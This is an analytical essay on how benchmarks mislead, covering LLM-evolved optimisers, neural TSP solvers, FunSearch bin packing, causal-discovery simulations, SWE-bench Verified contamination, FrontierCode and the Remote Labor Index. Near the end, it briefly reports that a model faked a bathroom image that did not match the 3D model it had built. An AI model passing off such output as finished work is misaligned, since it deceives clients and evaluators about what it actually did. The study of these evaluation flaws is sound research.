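Language models learn to program partly from published code, including biased heuristics. In *The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes*, Xu, Zhong and Yu (2026) applied a version of Kůdela's test to 329 published optimisers written by language models and 330 designed by people. On five-variable functions, they found centre bias in 1.9% of the AI-written programs that gave a valid result and in 45.8% of the human-designed ones.

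This difference could come from how the programs were selected, rather than from language models being better at designing optimisers. Most of the AI-written programs had won an automated search, in which a model writes many candidates and those that score best on a benchmark are kept. Those benchmarks mostly place the optimum away from the centre, so a program that favoured the centre would usually have been eliminated. The human-designed programs came from two public libraries, and nobody had selected them in this way.

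Xu and colleagues tested this explanation with a controlled experiment. In each of 40 runs, a small language model wrote 200 candidate optimisers, which the experimenters scored on 12 functions of five variables. The optimum was at or near the centre in 20 runs, and in the other 20 they moved it to a new random position every time they ran a candidate. When they tested the final programs on functions of ten variables, they found bias in five of the 20 from runs with a central optimum and in none of the 20 from runs with a moving one.

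The evidence is only suggestive. After a correction for testing at two sizes, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 9% of the time. The experimenters had also increased the number of runs per group from five to 20 after looking at early results.

A biased program took the lead at some point in six of the centred runs and three of the shifted ones. Five of the six still led at the end, but better-scoring programs replaced all three in the shifted runs. The model apparently proposed biased code under both conditions, and selection on the centred benchmark usually kept it.

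One surviving program succeeded because of a bug. It created rows of zeros for new candidates and never filled them in, so it kept testing zero, the exact centre of the range from −5 to 5. Another was a particle swarm, in which each candidate moves with a velocity. Its speed limit was 5, so a candidate at the edge that moved inwards at full speed landed exactly on zero. Xu and colleagues changed one feature of each program and reran both versions with new random seeds. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

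| Change to the program | Score with optimum near centre, before and after | Score with optimum moved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the empty rows with random values | 0.80, 0.44 | 0.43, 0.44 |
| Lower the speed limit from 5 to 4.7 | 0.74, 0.42 | 0.39, 0.39 |
| Start at a random point instead of the centre | 0.67, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.23 |

Repairing the bug lowered scores by 0.36 points on centred functions and did not lower them on the others. Luck added only about 0.03 points to the finished programs' training scores, compared with their scores on new runs. A held-out test on centred functions would have removed those 0.03 points, but the bug would still have looked like a major improvement.

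Kůdela's test also flagged the program in the last row, but that program belongs to a different category. It started its search at the centre, which is sensible if the optimum could be anywhere. On shifted functions, it lost more than half its score when it had to start at a random point instead. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether a feature still helps after the optimum moves, rather than whether the code refers to the centre.

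### Neural solvers for the travelling salesman problem

A neural TSP solver is a neural network trained on many instances, usually cities scattered at random over a square, to construct or improve tours. In the standard experiment, researchers train the network on instances of one size and test it on new instances of the same size from the same generator. The test instances are properly held out, but they differ from the training instances only by chance.

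In *FrontierCO*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 16 machine-learning solvers on instances of eight problems, which they collected from public libraries and competitions. The training data came from generators. Each solver had an hour per instance on one processor core, and the neural solvers also had a graphics processor. The TSP instances came from TSPLIB and Johnson's DIMACS challenge, with 29 easy ones of 1,002 to 18,512 cities and 19 hard ones of 10,000 to 10 million.

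In previously reported results, LEHD, a solver that builds a tour one city at a time, produced tours 0.72% longer than the optimum on a standard set of random instances. Its average gap was 10% on the easy FrontierCO instances and 77% on the hard ones.

Feng and colleagues scaled the gap so that it cannot exceed 100%. A tour about 11% longer than the best known one has a gap of 10%, a tour twice as long has a gap of 50%, and a run that produces no tour counts as 100%. An average of 77% may therefore come mostly from missing tours. A solver that failed on 14 of the 19 hard instances and had a gap of 10% on the other five would average 76%. On the largest instance, LEHD would have had to run its network 10 million times, once per city, and it returned no tour within the hour.

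The result is clear enough for a user with a large instance, but the comparison doesn't show how much size and structure each contributed to the decline, because the instances differed from the usual test set in both. A factorial experiment with uniform and clustered cities at several sizes would separate the two effects.

Feng and colleagues also asked whether the neural networks contributed anything. They compared two neural solvers with the simpler methods they were built on, and with the best classical solver for each problem. One of the problems was facility location, which is to choose where to open warehouses and which customers each should serve. These are the average gaps on the easy instances:

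| Problem | Simpler method alone | With the neural network | Best classical solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSP | 20.09% (2-OPT) | 4.19% (DIFUSCO) | 0.03% (LKH-3) |
| Facility location | 6.50% (SCIP) | 3.22% (GCNN) | 0.00% (Gurobi) |

The networks clearly helped. But a paper that compared DIFUSCO only with 2-OPT, a basic local search that exchanges two links at a time, could report that it cut the gap almost fivefold, even though its gap was about 140 times as large as that of LKH-3, a modern descendant of Lin–Kernighan. These experiments leave it unclear whether a network can improve an already strong heuristic.

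Another experiment by Feng and colleagues suggests why random cities may make neural solvers look better than they are. The Steiner tree problem is to connect certain points of a network with the least total length, using other points where that helps. The researchers trained one neural network to pick the useful extra points on instances with ordinary geometric distances, and another on instances without them. The first soon learned to predict the points well, but the second made no progress. They attribute the difference to such networks' reliance on local information, which is valuable when nearby points matter most and much less so when distances have no geometry.

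### FunSearch and online bin packing

In online bin packing, items arrive one at a time and the program has to place each in a bin before it sees the next. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch and used it to write heuristics for this problem. A language model writes a short function that scores every bin, and the program puts the item in the bin with the highest score. The search started from the Best Fit heuristic. FunSearch runs each function on training instances, shows the model some of the better ones, and asks for another.

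For one heuristic, the training set was 20 generated instances of the same kind as OR1, the first of four published sets with increasing numbers of items. For another, it was five instances with item sizes from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve that resembles the sizes in many scheduling problems. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then tested the finished heuristics on other instances and measured how many more bins they used than a lower bound:

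| Heuristic | OR1 | OR2 | OR3 | OR4 | Weibull, 5,000 items | Weibull, 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Fit | 6.42% | 6.45% | 5.74% | 5.23% | 4.23% | 4.00% |
| Best Fit | 5.81% | 6.06% | 5.37% | 4.94% | 3.98% | 3.79% |
| FunSearch | 5.30% | 4.19% | 3.11% | 2.47% | 0.68% | 0.03% |

The held-out test was sound and included much larger instances than those in training. The advantage over Best Fit grew with instance size. But the item sizes in OR1 to OR4 all come from one distribution, and those in the Weibull instances come from another.

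*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) explains why the heuristics win. In the OR sets, items have sizes from 20 to 100 and bins hold 150. Suppose a bin has 65 units left and an item of size 50 arrives. Best Fit may put it there, leaving 15 units, a tenth of the bin, that no later item can use. The FunSearch heuristic uses a bin only if the item would leave at most 7 units or more than 21. Otherwise it opens a new bin and keeps the old one for an item that fits better.

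The trick works only if the test instances contain few or no small items, since small items would fill the gaps that Best Fit leaves. The instances must also contain many items, or the one that fits well may never arrive. With 500 items, the heuristic used 2% fewer bins than Best Fit on average, but with fewer than 90 items, Best Fit was better.

In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) had already tested three FunSearch heuristics on other instances, along with two heuristics from a later system, Evolution of Heuristics. They compared these with five hand-made heuristics described in Johnson's 1973 thesis. The testbed had 6,064 instances in 12 sets, with bin capacities from 50 to 1.5 million. Many of the sets were designed for packing with all the items known in advance, so Sim and colleagues shuffled the items in those sets into a random order.

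Best Fit came first overall, using an average of 5.85% more bins than the lower bound. The FunSearch heuristic for the OR sets came second. The FunSearch heuristic for the Weibull instances came last on every set, including one with Weibull item sizes but different parameters, and its average excess was 113%. But Sim and colleagues confirmed that it was excellent on the kind of instance it was developed on, with an excess of 0.37% at 10,000 items.

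Specialised heuristics were sometimes the best. The third FunSearch heuristic was the outright winner on one of the 12 sets, and one from Evolution of Heuristics did best on the Weibull set. A company whose items always follow the same distribution would be right to use a specialised heuristic, but FunSearch's table doesn't justify replacing Best Fit everywhere.

Sim and colleagues also tried to improve the heuristics by automatically tuning their constants on five new instances from the original distributions. For the heuristic that produced the OR results, tuning raised the excess on OR4 from 2.47% to 5.16%, slightly worse than Best Fit's. Five instances were probably too few to choose about 20 constants, so chance differences between instances may have caused the increase even though the distribution stayed the same.

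Herrmann and Pallez replaced the AI-written code with a rule that has only two parameters, a and b. The rule puts an item in the fullest bin that can hold it if that would leave at most a units of free space. Otherwise it uses a bin where at least b units would remain, or opens a new bin if there is none. With a = 5 and b = 24, the rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's heuristic on the distribution of the OR sets. A similar rule beat the Weibull heuristic by 0.12%, practically a tie. Herrmann and Pallez chose the parameters within minutes on a laptop, while Sim and colleagues cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400 for one FunSearch experiment.

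The simple rule is also specialised. Herrmann and Pallez picked a and b separately for each distribution, and the rule has the same problem with short lists. But a reader can see what its parameters do and when they should help. FunSearch's Weibull heuristic is harder to understand. It subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score, and Herrmann and Pallez needed several rounds of experiments to understand its behaviour.

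Herrmann and Pallez argue that FunSearch's results on bin packing do not amount to a mathematical discovery, partly because they could find no earlier work on these particular distributions, so beating Best Fit there did not mean beating the best that experts could do. This is a fair objection to the comparison, but the system still deserves some credit. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had noticed that the heuristics avoid small gaps, which is the core of the later rule, and Herrmann and Pallez concede that knowing something better than Best Fit existed may have helped them.

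### AI-written solvers on competition instances

FrontierCO also included three systems in which a language model writes and revises a whole solver. During development, the systems could test their programs only on generated instances, so the library and competition instances came from a different source. Even so, one system, Self-Refine, wrote a program that beat the best classical solver on the easy instances of the independent set problem, which is to find the largest group of points in a network with no links between them. Another, FunSearch, wrote a program that beat the leading solver on ten hard vehicle routing instances with 3,000 to 30,000 customers.

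Feng and colleagues found that the systems mostly built these programs from known methods, such as simulated annealing and repeated local search. The vehicle-routing program, for instance, repeatedly improved one solution using several types of exchange. That may be why it generalized to new instances better than a scoring function fitted to one distribution of item sizes.

These wins were rare. Across all eight problems, the three systems had average gaps of 7% to 10% on easy instances and 19% to 31% on hard ones, and they did badly on the TSP. There were 48 comparisons (three systems on eight problems, with two sets of instances for each problem), so a few wins could be partly due to luck. The results are also from 2025, and language models have become much better at programming since then.

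SATLUTION, a system that researchers at Nvidia presented in 2025, passed a harder test. Its language-model agents started with solvers and formulas from the 2024 SAT competition and rewrote entire solvers, with tens of thousands of lines of code. The resulting solvers beat the human-designed winners of the 2025 competition on that year's formulas. The competition collects new formulas from many contributors every year, so this is better evidence than a held-out sample of the 2024 set would have been. The result still covers only the kinds of formula that people submit to the competition.

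## Benchmark comparisons in machine learning

Later readers applied the distinctions in Johnson's guide to machine learning, which the guide does not discuss. In machine learning, a programmer writes a training procedure, and running it on data produces the model that people use. Researchers compare these models mostly by racing them on shared benchmarks.

### Johnson's four kinds of paper applied to learned models

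Each of Johnson's four kinds of paper has a fairly close counterpart in machine learning. In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues wrote something like an application paper on a Google system that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. In Thai clinics, the system rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade, partly because nurses often had to take them in badly lit rooms.

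In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in a famous horse race on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The network's five best guesses missed the correct label on 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) is an example of an experimental analysis paper, which investigated why certain methods for finding causes did so well on simulated data. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) is closer to an experimental average-case paper, since it measures how well several ways of ordering variables match the true causal order in standard families of random networks.

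The analogy with experiments on algorithms is weaker for test instances. A trained image classifier takes a single photograph as an instance, but the procedure that trains it takes a whole dataset. A training procedure that wins on ImageNet has therefore won on only one instance, even though the test involves tens of thousands of photographs. This is little evidence that it would win on another dataset.

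A learned model's training data may also include the test. A TSP solver has no information about an instance in advance unless its author tuned it on that instance. But if a language model was trained on much of the public internet, its training data may include both the questions and the answers, even if its developers never meant to use them. Holding test instances out of tuning does not prevent this if they are already on a public website.

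Natural data has no generator that a researcher can inspect, so she can't change the seed to get another ImageNet, or double one property of the photographs while keeping the rest fixed. She also can't fully check the answers by computer. A computer can add up the distances in a travelling salesman tour, but the correct label for a photograph is whatever the people who labelled it decided.

### Simulated causal data

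Causal discovery means working out from measurements which variables cause which. Researchers rarely know the true answer for real data, so they often test their methods on simulated data. A generator draws a random directed acyclic graph (DAG), a network of arrows from causes to effects with no loops. It then computes each variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise. Because the generator draws the arrows, weights and noise independently, the simulated datasets are unstructured random instances.

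Reisach and colleagues found that such data usually gives the causal order away, because effects tend to vary more than their causes. Suppose that rainfall, A, affects the growth of a plant, B, and that both are in centimetres:

B = wA + N,

where N is noise that is independent of A. The variance of B is then

Var(B) = w² Var(A) + Var(N).

If w, Var(A) and Var(N) are all 1, B has a variance of 2, twice that of A.

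Many methods choose the network with the smallest squared error, which is the total variance left unexplained. In the network where A causes B, the error is A's variance plus the noise in B, or 1 + 1 = 2. In the network where B causes A, the error is B's variance plus the unexplained half of A's, or 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The method therefore correctly chooses A as the cause.

If someone records the rainfall in millimetres instead, the numbers for A become ten times as large and their variance 100 times as large, although nothing about the plant has changed.

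| Scale of the data | Error if A causes B | Error if B causes A |
|---|---|---|
| Both in centimetres | 2 | 2.5 |
| A in millimetres, B in centimetres | 101 | 52 |
| Both rescaled to a variance of 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With millimetres the method picks the wrong direction, and after both variables are rescaled to the same variance it cannot choose. In general, if r is the correlation between A and B, the error for "A causes B" minus the error for "B causes A" is

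r² × (Var(A) − Var(B)).

For two variables, then, choosing the smaller error just means calling the one with the smaller variance the cause.

The pattern gets stronger in larger networks because each variable passes on the variance it has accumulated. A common generator draws positive and negative weights with sizes spread evenly between 0.5 and 2. Two-thirds of these sizes are above 1, and a weight of that size makes the effect vary more than its cause even without noise, unless the effect's other causes partly cancel that cause's influence. The average squared weight is 1.75, so in a chain where each variable after the first has one cause and every noise variance is 1, the expected variances of the first five variables are 1, 2.75, 5.8, 11.2 and 20.6.

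To measure the pattern, Reisach and colleagues defined varsortability as the proportion of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 means that variance gives no information about the order. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their simulations, which used common settings from the literature.

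They then wrote a deliberately simple method, sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance and uses a standard regression technique to decide which earlier variables affect each later one. They compared it with two respected methods, NOTEARS and GOLEM, on networks of up to 50 variables with 1,000 observations each. Sortnregress matched both, though it finds the causal order only by sorting.

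Rescaling every variable to a variance of 1 made sortnregress no better than a random order. It also made NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise far worse. A second version of GOLEM, which allows unequal noise, improved after rescaling but still did not recover the right network.

With normally distributed noise, several networks can fit the same data equally well, as in the last row of the table, and no method can choose among them from the data alone. Failing to find the exact network on rescaled data is therefore not necessarily a fault, but NOTEARS and GOLEM did not reliably find the set of equally good networks either. Reisach and colleagues attribute the good results on raw data to the methods' first optimisation steps, which tend to favour arrows towards variables with a large variance, though they call this part of the explanation a conjecture.

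Rescaling doesn't remove every clue to causal order. In a chain of four variables with all weights and noise variances equal to 1, the variables have variances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlations between neighbours are √(1/2), √(2/3) and √(3/4), or about 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87, and rescaling leaves them unchanged. A rule that orients chains so that these correlations increase from cause to effect would therefore orient this one correctly. Reisach and colleagues found that such a rule also beats chance on random chains.

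On a real dataset of protein measurements, varsortability was only 0.57 and no method had a consistent advantage. The simulations had favored methods that used a pattern nearly absent from the one real dataset in the comparison. Independent random distances had misled researchers on the asymmetric TSP in a similar way. In both cases, though, researchers could trace the fault because they knew exactly how the generator worked.

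### Causal benchmarks since 2021

In 2023, Reisach and others identified a second pattern, one that remains after rescaling. As *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) explains, they sorted variables by R², the proportion of a variable's variance that a regression can explain, which does not depend on units. Other researchers have since designed generators to avoid both patterns. *Causal Discovery for Irregularly Time Series with Consistency Guarantees* (2025) uses one such design and tests its method at several levels of R²-sortability to show how much the results depend on R²-sortability.

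The original problem persists. *Composable Causality* (2026) introduced a toolkit for simulated data recorded over time and found an average varsortability of 0.93 in its raw benchmark. A sorting method scored 0.93 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, while the specialised method DYNOTEARS scored 0.99. The toolkit now includes rescaled versions of the data and records varsortability for every dataset. It also runs the sorting method by default, so researchers can compare a new method's score with what sorting alone achieves.

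A method can beat sorting by variance and still exploit variance, if it also does something else useful. *Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship* (2026) reports that its method, GLIDE, beat sorting by variance in three of four tests on networks of 500 variables, and concludes that GLIDE is relatively independent of sortability. Running GLIDE on the same data before and after rescaling would test that conclusion more directly.

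Some researchers think the reaction has gone too far. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) cites evidence that sortability may be a real property of some data, and suggests that researchers could state it as an assumption instead of always removing it. This is reasonable when they have grounds for the assumption, such as variables that share a natural unit. But users usually can't check it on their own data, because calculating varsortability requires the true network.

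### Baselines with equal tuning

Hooker had asked how much work a researcher should put into tuning her competitor's program. Several groups in machine learning later did this tuning. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom used an automatic tuner on three neural-network designs for predicting text. The oldest, the LSTM from 1997, beat the newer designs that had supposedly overtaken it.

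In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018), Mario Lucic and colleagues found a similar result for networks that generate images. With enough tuning and restarts, most variants reached similar scores, and none consistently beat the original method. Part of the gain in earlier papers had apparently come from using more computing time on the new variant than on the old one.

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach examined 18 neural methods for recommending products, all from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simpler methods, properly tuned, often beat six of these, and the seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

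These studies are good evidence that many published margins were too large, and they give reason to distrust a small lead over an untuned baseline. But some new designs do help. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, later beat LSTMs by a wide margin on large collections of text.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

Researchers had also used the same test sets for years, so some suspected that image classifiers had become fitted to the photographs in them. Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected new test photographs for ImageNet and a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them.

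On new photographs, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and by 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10. But the models' ranking hardly changed, and those that had been best on the old photographs generally lost the least. If the gains had come from years of tuning on the old test set, the newer and better models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder.

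In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues found a reason for the drop in accuracy. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the difficulty of the old photographs by asking workers whether each picture fitted its label. Because only a few workers judged each picture, some pictures got high agreement by luck and were harder than that agreement suggested. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of an average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

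A 2019 study of more than 100 public competitions on the website Kaggle also found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Results on these benchmarks were therefore more reliable for ranking models than critics had feared, but they were a poor guide to the accuracy a user should expect on new pictures.

These results came from models trained on specified sets of examples, but with language models there is a separate worry that the training data included the test itself. One response is to generate new versions of fixed questions. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made templates from 100 school arithmetic problems and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. A template might read "Ana buys x boxes of y eggs and breaks z", with rules to keep the answer sensible.

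Most of the models scored lower on the new versions of the problems than on the originals, but GPT-4o's score barely changed. The drops may have occurred because the models had memorized the original problems, or because the new numbers made the arithmetic harder. Adding an irrelevant detail, such as that some of the fruit was smaller than average, caused larger drops. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, lost about 65 points, and OpenAI's o1-preview lost about 17. All these models date from 2024, and such school problems are now too easy to distinguish between the leading models. The method is still useful because a researcher can vary the numbers, the wording and the irrelevant details separately, as Hooker recommended for SAT formulas.

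### Selection on a leaderboard

Developers can select favorable results even when every visitor to a benchmark supplies a new test. Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues showed that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and could choose which result to publish. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

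New votes after publication would remove any gain from luck in picking the best of 27 versions, but not a gain from picking the version whose style visitors like best. Meta first showed a version of Llama 4 Maverick on the site that it had optimised for conversation, and this version ranked second in April 2025. The downloadable version ranked 32nd.

Access to the votes was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. A company with more votes can train its next model to suit the site's visitors. The organisers disputed parts of the analysis and replied that any developer could ask for private tests, but a small developer would have had fewer resources to prepare and compare 27 versions.

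### SWE-bench Verified

Programming tests seem less open to this kind of selection, because a computer can run the code. In SWE-bench, a model gets a bug report or request from a real open-source project, together with the project's code, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. In 2024, OpenAI helped produce SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems chosen after a review by software engineers. Scores on it became standard in companies' announcements of new models.

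OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that developers stop reporting scores on the benchmark. The company had audited the 138 of its 500 problems that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem did not mention. One imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that belonged to a different request.

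That percentage applies only to problems o3 found difficult. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the total could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The *SWE-bench Verified* page of Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of models, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI also found that models from three companies could recall parts of the problems or their solutions. Given a short excerpt from one problem description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix that the project had adopted. OpenAI found such cases by using another model, which had been given the solution, to prompt each model for up to 15 rounds. These prompts might have leaked hints, so OpenAI used a separate model to check the strongest examples for leaks.

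Scores kept rising anyway. DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports Anthropic's figure of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, or 475 of the 500 problems. OpenAI had found no serious fault in 418 of the problems, so the model must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have seen the solutions in training or been good at guessing what the tests required, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

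A model's score also depends on the program around it, which gives the model tools, runs its commands and determines when to stop. Epoch AI upgraded its version of this program in February 2026, along with the test environment and the limits on text, and scores improved significantly. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a new official run because the scores did not come from the companies that make the models. The run also used the same small program for every model, which makes the comparison fairer. A user who buys a model with its maker's own tools may still get a different result.

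A project may also reject AI-written code that passes the tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers (the people who decide which changes enter a project) from three projects to review 296 AI-written changes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to feedback, so METR does not treat the result as a basic limit on what they can do.

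Replacing the benchmark with a similar one may not be enough. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which showed fewer signs of leaked solutions. OpenAI's later post *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* described a coding evaluation with faults like those in SWE-bench Verified. It explained that developers write tests to check one change, not to judge every possible solution.

### Mergeable code

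FrontierCode is meant to measure what METR's maintainers judged. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released it in June 2026. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers also listed the flaws that would make them refuse a change. A change with any of these flaws scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many further criteria it meets, such as readability.

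In one task, the model has to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 did this for the first line of each long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the screen. The output is correct today, so an ordinary test would pass, but the solution fails the maintainer's criteria because the lines of a warning would end up in different places if someone later changed where the function sends them.

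Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, uses 55% more projects and has larger tasks with more requirements. All eight models that Cognition ran on both versions 1.1 and 2.0 scored lower on 2.0. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed first and GPT-6 Astra second, but SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth as its score fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. Unlike Recht and colleagues, Cognition deliberately changed the test's difficulty and content, so the lower scores do not show that anyone had overfitted the old version.

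A score of 49% on FrontierCode means that at least 49% of the changes clear every hard requirement. The proportion is probably higher, because a change can clear them all and still lose points for style. The score is therefore not the percentage of changes that maintainers would merge. Tests and language models, not maintainers, check each new change against criteria that the maintainers wrote in advance, and a change may have a fault that nobody thought to list.

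### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) goes further beyond programming. Its 240 projects include architectural plans, animations and data analysis, and most are past jobs that the researchers bought from freelancers. Each has the original instructions, the client's files and the professional's finished work. The median job had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. People compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

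The best system passed 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared in October 2025. Many failures were basic, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video in place of an eight-minute one. The best published score is now 41.3%, in the table of results in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also has the best FrontierCode score:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
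| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 17.9% |

The models did not all run at the same effort setting, and small gaps between their scores mean little. On the Remote Labor Index, the half-point gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra is about one project. Fable 5.2's 20-point lead is far too large to be explained by luck on a project or two.

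Both benchmarks are closer to Johnson's application paper than SWE-bench is, because the tasks come from real work and the standard is whether someone would accept the result. But they are not application papers in Johnson's sense, where a factory uses the algorithm to drill more boards, because no client was waiting for these animations. The index also leaves out work that needs conversation with a client, teamwork or a long wait for results. Of the 64 categories on the freelance site Upwork, 43 met the selection rules and 23 are in the final set.

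Keeping most of the tasks private makes it unlikely that a model has trained on the answers, but outsiders then have to trust the people who run the tests. Epoch AI, which calls SWE-bench Verified flawed, lists its *FrontierCode 1.1* under "Not enough info".

Human judgement is expensive, and its reliability is harder to establish than it looks. Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. But almost all the work failed in 2025, and two people who each accepted a random 3% of it would also agree about 94% of the time. Agreement on the much better work of 2026 would be a better measure of how reliable the scores are.

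Replacing the human evaluators with a model has not worked so far. The Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, describes in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* an automatic judge that it had adjusted to match people's verdicts on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. It ranked the models nearly correctly but greatly overstated how good the new ones were. For instance, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that did not resemble its 3D model, and a judge has to open the 3D file to notice. FrontierCode's automatic graders answer narrower questions, but they could have a similar weakness.

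These scores also don't explain why one model does better than another. Fable 5.2 is less than four points ahead of Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode but nearly twice as good on freelance projects. Project length doesn't explain the difference either, since the Center for AI Safety found that models succeeded no less often on projects that had taken people longer.

The rise over time has several possible causes. Between the first results and Claude Fable 5's 15.8%, the Center for AI Safety gave the systems better tools, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticises the work until it improves. It also allowed Fable 5 $150 per project and the other new models $50, because Fable 5 costs more to run. The Center says the critic helps but does not report by how much. Running one of the 2025 models with the new tools, and Fable 5 without the critic, would separate improvement in the models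 from the effect of changes in the setup.
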